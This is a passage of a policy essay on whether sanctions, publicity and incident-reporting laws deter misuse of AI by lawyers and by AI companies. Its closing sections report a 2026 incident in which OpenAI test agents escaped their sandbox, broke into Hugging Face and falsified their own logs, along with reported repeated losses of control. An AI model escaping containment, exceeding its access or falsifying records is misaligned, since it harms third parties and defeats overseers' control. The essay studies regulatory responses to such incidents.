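If a second lawyer at a firm the size of Morgan & Morgan offended a few years after the first, that would be weak evidence of whether the first sanction worked, because at the 2026 rate a firm with 1,000 average lawyers would have an entry about once every three years on average. In a two-lawyer office, a second offender would be remarkable. A second offender matters more when the judge has also sanctioned the firm, as Manasco did in *Rivera*, because then the firm has had its own reason to change.

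Pfefferkorn's five repeaters account for 12 of the 114 cases. If each of the other 102 cases involved one lawyer, she had 107 lawyers in all, and about 5% of them appeared more than once. This 5% isn't a reoffending rate, both for the reason Panichi's cases illustrate and because most of the lawyers had only a few months in which to get caught again. The list also doesn't show who has stopped going to court, or who reoffended without anyone noticing. Charlotin's main table doesn't name the lawyers in most entries, so Pfefferkorn had to look them up in court records.

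The 5% also can't be compared with the rate for the right group, lawyers who filed a fake and were not caught, because by definition they are not on the list. The 5% is more than 100 times the yearly rate for AI-using lawyers in general, but this hardly means that sanctions make people careless, because lawyers who have filed one unchecked brief were already more likely than others to file another.

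### Has the sanctions regime failed?

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suspected in 2023 that the story of *Mata* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers". Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post about Charlotin's list, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. Many legal writers have come to the same view. Rodriguez (2026), a law professor, makes the most developed argument for it in *Harboring No Hallucinations*. He reviewed Rule 11 decisions about lawyers' fake citations and concluded that the sanctions regime "has failed to deter", pointing to the growing number of cases, the inconsistency between judges, and individual fines that ranged from $250 to $7,500.

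The growing number of cases is Rodriguez's weakest evidence, and it was weak for the same reason when Manasco relied on it in the Alabama case. It doesn't show how many fakes lawyers would have filed without sanctions, so it can't establish whether sanctions deter. Rodriguez himself writes that the spread of AI among lawyers increases the risk of hallucinations in court papers, so the cases could have multiplied under any sanctions regime. If 900,000 lawyers now use AI and *Mata* persuaded half of them to check their citations, the profession would still produce far more fakes than in 2023.

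His argument from incentives is stronger because it does not depend on the trend. A lawyer saves time on every unchecked brief, gets caught on few of them, and when caught usually pays nothing or a few thousand dollars. The median of $3,000 equals the fine in the earlier worked example, where the expected fine was $30 and the saving was $800. Unless the damage to reputation is large, current fines are too small to deter a lawyer who calculates. This is a reason to expect weak deterrence, but it doesn't measure the effect.

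Pfefferkorn offers another explanation, that the problem persists because the warnings do not reach everyone. Dozens of cases joined the list after the American Bar Association published its formal advice on AI in July 2024, and she infers that some lawyers never read the news stories about their colleagues. Larger fines would not influence those lawyers any more than smaller ones. She suggests making every lawyer in every court sign a statement that AI tools can make mistakes, but expects some would sign and still file fabricated material.

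Rodriguez wants to amend Rule 11 so that lawyers no longer get 21 days to withdraw a filing with hallucinated citations. The theory of self-reporting partly supports this, because the grace period rewards lawyers only after an opponent has found the problem. But abolishing it would also make the case count less reliable as a measure of misuse. Lawyers who withdraw a brief in time may never appear in a judge's decision. Without the grace period some of them would, so the count would rise even if lawyers filed no more hallucinated citations.

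### Better records

Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis and leads a law firm's AI practice, wants Congress to replace informal lists with official statistics. In Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), he proposes requiring the office that administers the federal courts to report AI-related sanctions and fee awards every year. The office already publishes figures on sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases, which Roberts says has not interfered with judges' independence. He hopes the data would show whether larger fines or judges' standing orders on AI deter misuse.

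Because judges would supply the data, Roberts's proposal avoids the main weakness of incident registers, which depend on people reporting their own failures. It would also remove differences between volunteers' search methods. But Roberts wants aggregate figures, and totals can't show whether the same lawyer appeared more than once. They would also leave out state courts, warnings, and every fake that no judge noticed. Official statistics on sanctions would therefore measure E more accurately but provide no information about N or c.

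The reports would be much more useful if they gave, for each sanction, the date of the filing, a code that identifies the lawyer without publishing the name, and whether the judge ordered notice to clients or other courts. Researchers could then at least put offences and sanctions in the right order.

### A study that could answer the question

A proper test has to count fake citations whether or not anyone has complained about them. Researchers could draw a random sample of briefs from each month since 2019, use software to check every citation against court records, and have a person look up any the software can't find. Briefs from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would show how often typing errors or gaps in the database make a citation look fake. Any increase above that rate in later briefs is probably due to AI. Because the sample would include fakes that no judge noticed, changes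 in how often courts catch them would not affect the result.

The sample has to be large. If 1% of briefs contain a fake and publicity halves that, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one brief in 1,000 contains a fake, they would need about 47,000 in each group. Software can check that many briefs, which would be impossible by hand.

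General deterrence could be tested by comparing courts. Some federal districts have issued a widely reported order with a notice clause, at different times, and others have not, much as states adopted breach laws in different years. If publicity deters lawyers, fakes in their briefs should fall in a district after its first such order, compared with districts that have not had one and with self-represented litigants in the same court. Lawyers everywhere have heard of *Mata*, though, so this would measure only the added effect of a local order.

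A court could test the effect of publicity more reliably by sending its next sanctions order to a random half of the lawyers who practise there. It could leave the offender's name out of some copies, as in the experiment suggested by the theory, to help separate the effect of fear from that of instruction. The court could then use the citation check to compare how many fake citations appeared in each group's later briefs.

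Specific deterrence is harder to measure because there are few offenders. Suppose 5% of lawyers reoffend after a warning and 2.5% after a notification order. Detecting that difference would take about 900 lawyers in each group, and the list had only 587 US entries for lawyers in October. Checking all of a lawyer's later briefs, including those no one complained about, would give much more information per person.

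The random sample would also supply the missing comparison group, lawyers who filed a fake that nobody noticed. They differ from the sanctioned lawyers mostly in luck, although judges and opponents probably notice the most blatant fakes first. Researchers could also compare lawyers across judges. Federal courts assign most cases to judges at random, so lawyers whose judges order notice should be much like lawyers whose judges only fine them.

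If the researchers found a fake citation that no one had noticed, telling the court would remove the lawyer from the unpunished comparison group, but keeping quiet might let somebody lose a case because of a decision that does not exist. Studying only closed cases would reduce the problem, but the losing side might still want to reopen one.

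## AI companies: ordered notices and incident reporting

The lawyers on Charlotin's list misused products built by others. Regulators have far less often made the companies that build or sell AI admit a failure to anyone, and the handful of orders is too small for the kind of counting that researchers do with court decisions. Researchers can still follow each order to see who learned what, whether the notice went out, and whether the company changed.

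### Letters to customers

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer", an AI service that wrote legal documents and gave advice. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check its output. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. Under it, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

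The letters make this a notification order, though the company agreed to it. According to the FTC's case page, they were meant to warn subscribers about the limits of the legal features. That warning is useful to a subscriber who signed a contract drafted by the service and can still have it checked. The letters look weak as a deterrent. The recipients had subscribed two to four years earlier, and many had presumably left. Prospective customers, whose money DoNotPay still wanted, got no letter. And because the company admitted nothing, the letters could report only a settlement, whereas the Alabama order put a judge's finding of misconduct in front of every client.

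No public record seems to exist of how many subscribers read the letter or cancelled after it. Even if DoNotPay's advertising has become more careful, we couldn't attribute that to the letters, because the same order banned the unsupported claims. A company that breaks a final FTC order also risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate, which probably worries a seller more than embarrassment in front of former customers.

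The FTC has since used the same remedy in a case where the recipients had more reason to act. In August 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was right only 53% of the time on ordinary writing. Workado had to email customers about the settlement. A teacher who had accused a pupil because of the tool's result could then reconsider, but was not required to tell the pupil.

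An earlier settlement, with the security company Evolv in November 2024, went further by letting certain schools cancel their contracts for its AI weapons scanners. The share of schools that cancelled would be a more direct measure of R, the business a company loses when its customers hear the news, than most notification orders provide.

### The campaign Italy ordered

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 30 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, and blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April it listed the conditions for lifting the block, including a public information campaign.

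In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, it found, among other things, that the company had failed to report a data breach of 20 March 2023 and had never run the campaign. Nairametrics (2024) reported that the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, and that OpenAI had to agree the content with the authority. The campaign was meant to explain how ChatGPT collects people's data for training and how they can object.

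This differed somewhat from a publication order, because the advertisements would have taught Italians about their rights and need not have focused on what OpenAI had done wrong. OpenAI would have had to pay for them and might have lost some users who chose to withhold their data, but the advertisements carried less stigma than the British notices in which a company announces its own conviction.

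The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025, three months after the announcement, and the Garante later removed it from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), by OpenAI's law firm Wilson Sonsini, confirms that the annulment cancelled the campaign as well as the fine. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court considered only the first, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes as a single procedural point. The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI trained its models unlawfully.

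OpenAI appears to have run neither campaign, so the Italian case provides no evidence on whether such publicity works. It does show another factor in deterrence, since a company will discount any penalty by the chance that a court strikes it down. If OpenAI's lawyers had given the decision a one-in-three chance of surviving, the €15 million fine would have deterred the company only as much as a €5 million fine that was sure to stand, and the campaign's deterrent effect would also have fallen by two-thirds.

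In April 2023, OpenAI published an explanation of how it used data, gave Europeans a form for objecting, and began asking new Italian users their age. The Garante ended its block on ChatGPT after about four weeks. The block is the most likely reason for these changes, because OpenAI lost users every day until it complied. A publicity order suspended by a court puts no such pressure on a company during the appeal.

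### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Standing duties to report incidents apply without a regulator having to win a case first. The oldest one aimed at AI products dates from 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA says that before the order it had few sources of timely crash reports, and that they were inconsistent across manufacturers.

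The order covers automated driving systems, such as robotaxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Without the 30-second rule, a crash could go unreported if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. NHTSA publishes the reports with the companies named and some details removed.

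The reporting duty has become more precise and lighter. The 2023 amendment redefined when a system counts as "engaged" and gave companies five days to report less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). Another amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, streamlined reporting again. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as part of a plan to speed up the development of automated vehicles. NHTSA's chief counsel said companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, 2025, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*).

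The order was to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA announced that it would propose a permanent rule. In a supporting statement, the Department of Transportation argued for continuing the reports in the meantime. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* backed the extension and called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety work.

### What Cruise left out

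On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. California's Public Utilities Commission settled with Cruise for a $112,500 fine in June 2024, and NHTSA settled for $1.5 million that September. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

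These penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines are very unlikely to have determined whether Cruise reported fully or partially. The main penalty for concealment was losing the permit. In the concealment condition, S was enormous and q, the chance that the truth came out, was close to one, because the crash happened on a city street and the car had filmed it. Cruise concealed the dragging anyway. The people who wrote the reports either misjudged their chances or did not weigh them at all, and in either case it is not clear that a larger statutory fine would have helped.

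Nobody can say whether the punishment reformed Cruise, because General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition. The Cruise case was the industry's most publicised reporting case, but it did not make every other company report on time. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which may be true, and a late report is different from a false one.

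Because the law required a report, leaving out the dragging was itself an offence, whoever was to blame for the crash. Publicity alone could not have had this effect, since a company with no duty to report can usually tell the public as much or as little as it likes.

### Why crash counts mislead

Ranking companies by their number of published reports can easily put them in the wrong order, because some drive much farther than others. Suppose one robotaxi firm reports ten crashes in a year over one million miles, and another reports 40 over 20 million miles. The second firm has four times as many reports but only two crashes per million miles, compared with ten for the first. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report mileage, but the agency's settlement with Cruise did require regular figures on fleet size and miles driven.

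Reporting also depends on what a company can know. A carmaker learns of most crashes if its vehicles send crash data over the phone network, but otherwise it learns only of those that customers complain about. Two companies may report the same crash if one built the vehicle and the other operated it. A robotaxi that another driver hits from behind at a red light is on the list just like one that caused the collision.

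Trends in the number of reports are also unreliable, because a change in the criteria, such as the one in June 2025, can change the number without any change on the roads. To test deterrence with the register, a researcher would have to count only crashes that were reportable throughout the period and divide by miles driven. Severe crashes would be the best choice because police and hospitals record them independently, which makes them hard to hide. These independent records are the main reason car crashes are easier to study than most failures of AI models, which may happen on a company's own computers with nobody else watching.

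### Incident laws for AI models

California's SB 53 is the only American law on frontier AI models already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce this requirement until August 2026. The table relies mostly on a comparison by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The EU deadlines come from a Code of Practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed and Meta has not.

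| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from access to stolen model files; a catastrophic risk that comes true; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | A similar list, but a reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breach; serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
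| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Public access | None to individual reports | None to individual reports | Officials must keep reports confidential |
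| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes such as biological weapons or an AI system that escapes control. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

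Besides its shorter deadline, New York's law differs from California's mainly in how certain a developer must be before it has to report an incident. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), so a developer that is still investigating can wait. In New York, the deadline runs from when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

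California and New York require little detail in incident reports. A Californian report must give the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York requires a "short and plain statement". The EU's code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures, with updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the problem. The European report would therefore be much more useful to a regulator trying to prevent another incident.

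The penalties differ by even more. The AI Act's maximum, which The Next Web described in August 2026 when the Commission's powers took effect, would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. At the one-in-five chance of discovery used earlier, California's maximum and New York's maximum for a first violation would each make reporting worthwhile only for a developer that expects disclosure to cost it less than $250,000. The EU's maximum would raise that threshold to $150 million for the developer with a $20 billion turnover. This assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum for a missing report, which it has never done.

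Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law. From 2028, it requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. The theory of self-reporting suggests that reporting duties depend on audits to work, but these audits may expose fewer unreported incidents than one would expect. METR notes that they cover the section of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor could approve a company that had never reported an incident it should have.

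Employees and the public can also expose a hidden incident. Developers in California may not retaliate against employees in safety roles who report a serious danger to the Attorney General. The state's reporting portal also accepts incident reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York's RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue, as the insurance publisher IRMI points out, so only the Attorney General can. These routes can raise q only if somebody outside the company's leadership knows what happened.

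### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first large test of these rules came in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an internal OpenAI test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The public learned of the breach in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed what | Who heard | Under which duty |
|---|---|---|---|
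| 16 July | Hugging Face: an automated intruder had broken in | The public, with advice to users; law enforcement | Breach laws, if the intruder took personal data; otherwise voluntary |
| 20 July | OpenAI: a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | The public | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI: its own models had carried out the Hugging Face attack | The public; law enforcement and other authorities | None that California recognised |
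| 29 July | Hugging Face: a 23-page report. OpenAI: a seven-point update | The public | None |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, another research group: an independent report | The public | None; OpenAI chose to give them access |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave users the most practical warning. It recommended that they replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and review recent activity on their accounts. The company could not yet identify the attacker. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intruder without help, and OpenAI realised only some days later that its own test was responsible.

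OpenAI's candour is hard to interpret because, by the time it spoke, the victim had published an account and told the police, so the truth was much more likely to come out. A lawyer who confesses after the other side has failed to find a case he cited is in a similar position. The 20 July disclosure is better evidence of openness because no outsider seems to have forced it, though it too came after Hugging Face's announcement.

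Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration and argued that no company would solve AI safety by "working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Others in the industry called for more detail, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July, and OpenAI promised a technical report once it had completed a review with outside advisers. After the short update of 29 July, security researchers and executives still wanted lessons they could use themselves, according to Fortune (2026).

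The investigators disclosed limits on their independent report. OpenAI confined them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. These are the areas where a company is most likely to look careless. OpenAI could set the scope because the report was voluntary, whereas Cruise committed a crime by leaving the worst part of an incident out of a compulsory report.

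### Below the threshold

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

KQED's summary is a little too narrow, because METR's comparison includes a trigger that requires no injury, which is a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls. The statute limits this to deception outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and requires signs of a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, and the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the trigger applied.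 But the office that receives the reports disagreed, and companies will plan around its reading.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since a state office with thousands of trivial reports would struggle to find the important ones. But an out-of-control AI system breaking into another company is close to what the law's supporters had in mind. Like the FDA's forms for AI medical devices, which start from an injured patient, the threshold misses failures that have not hurt anyone yet.

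New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference if its officials had read their similar list of incidents in the same way.

The European rules probably came closer to covering the attack. Their list includes serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline, and sets no minimum number of deaths. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this puts such testing outside the law. Their argument seems to fit the unreleased model involved in the attack better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named.

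### What followed

OpenAI faced investigation even though it had no duty to report. In August, a group of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

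California sued on 16 November. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that the company refused to give details of all the incidents. The complaint says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas by sending mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

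OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

According to Smalley, the state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance. It wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, repayment to anyone who lost money, and an order to stop the unlawful practices. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count violations by the number of people deceived, which would make the total far larger. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) emphasises the changes the state wants the court to order, which could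 matter more than penalties of either size because they could slow down research.

The case alleges, in part, that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety. Where no law requires a report, a company can avoid making misleading statements about an incident by publishing nothing. Lawsuits over misleading accounts therefore make companies more honest in what they publish, but may also lead them to publish less. A notification duty would remove the second effect because staying silent would also be illegal.

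Europe has been slower. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

It is too early to measure the effect on the companies' conduct. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until it had stronger controls, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Deterrence is supposed to produce expensive precautions like these, but a company whose models have just attacked a third party has reasons to improve its security even without publicity, and OpenAI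 paused the Astra work because it found that the model could carry out sophisticated attacks.

Other companies became more open. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Afterwards Anthropic publicised more incidents and Meta disclosed some too. The number of known incidents rose because companies disclosed more, so the rise doesn't show how often AI systems escape. The new openness had limits. Mission Local's September account mentions a Reuters report linking OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before.

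### What confidential reports can deter

A confidential report can still hurt the company that files it. California may share the report with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, and an official who receives a third report about the same kind of failure will probably ask harder questions. Reporting therefore raises the expected sanction through the formal penalty, F, even though customers never hear about it. This is mostly specific deterrence, because rivals do not see the report.

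The threat deters companies only to the extent that the state is willing to act on it. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This is a normal rule for prosecutors and protects companies from unproven accusations, but it also prevents other developers from learning from this case whether a complaint leads to anything.

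Confidential reports cannot cause the reputational loss, R, that drove the better-documented successes of publicity, in which the news reached people who dealt with the offender and could act on it. Businesses choosing between AI suppliers will not find out which of them has lost control of a model, and neither will investors, insurers or the engineers these companies compete to hire. California's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be as anonymous as New York's. The state will probably leave out any useful detail, because so few developers are large enough to fall under the law's strictest duties that such detail would identify the company.

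SB 53 also does not require a developer to notify an organisation that its AI system has hacked, although a company must notify its customers when hackers steal its data. OpenAI says that it has told the affected organisations, but in another case the victim might never learn who attacked it. A rule modelled on the Alabama judge's notice clause, which required the order to be given to opponents and courts, could require a developer to warn the owner of any outside system that its models had entered. The warning would be due within days and need not be public. Such a rule would do more to limit the damage than to deter, but it would also deter, because a victim who knows the culprit can sue.

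The case for keeping reports confidential is that publicity would discourage some reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. On that view, a confidential report serves its purpose once officials have read it, and Singer and colleagues want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Gathering evidence is a sensible reason to have the law, but it is a different reason from deterrence, and a state that wants both will have to decide how much reporting it would give up for a public list.

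Some critics doubt that even the evidence is arriving. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of California's Assembly, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law also requires large developers to send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using models internally. These summaries are confidential too, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI's included anything about tests like the one that went wrong.

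### Who wants the law changed

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and to follow stronger cybersecurity rules during development. Monitoring would help developers notice when a model escapes, and no penalty can make them report an escape they haven't noticed.

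The request also suits OpenAI. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said smaller competitors may be unable to absorb costs that OpenAI can. Even if that is true, monitoring would be no less useful, and a revenue threshold like the $500 million one already in SB 53 would spare the smaller firms.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying it could give the public "a false sense of security". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that under SB 1047, audits and a duty to take preventive measures could have started earlier. Newsom's office replies that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change.

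The disagreement is partly about whether disclosure is enough. Calvin compared the break-in to an outbreak of food poisoning, after which a supplier withdraws its lettuce while the FDA investigates. He complained that OpenAI was in effect telling people that the break-in might happen again. A warning, whether public or confidential, helps little when the company issuing it does not know how to prevent a repeat. This is also an objection to using publicity to deter developers, but it is weaker for the failures in this case that had known remedies. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI overlooked obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out, a failure that a company can address by checking its own alarms.

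The federal government may override state reporting duties before there is enough evidence to judge whether they deter misuse. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to override state AI laws, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A developer that expects a court or Congress to overturn a state's reporting duty will give less weight to the penalties for breaking it, just as OpenAI could with the Italian fine.
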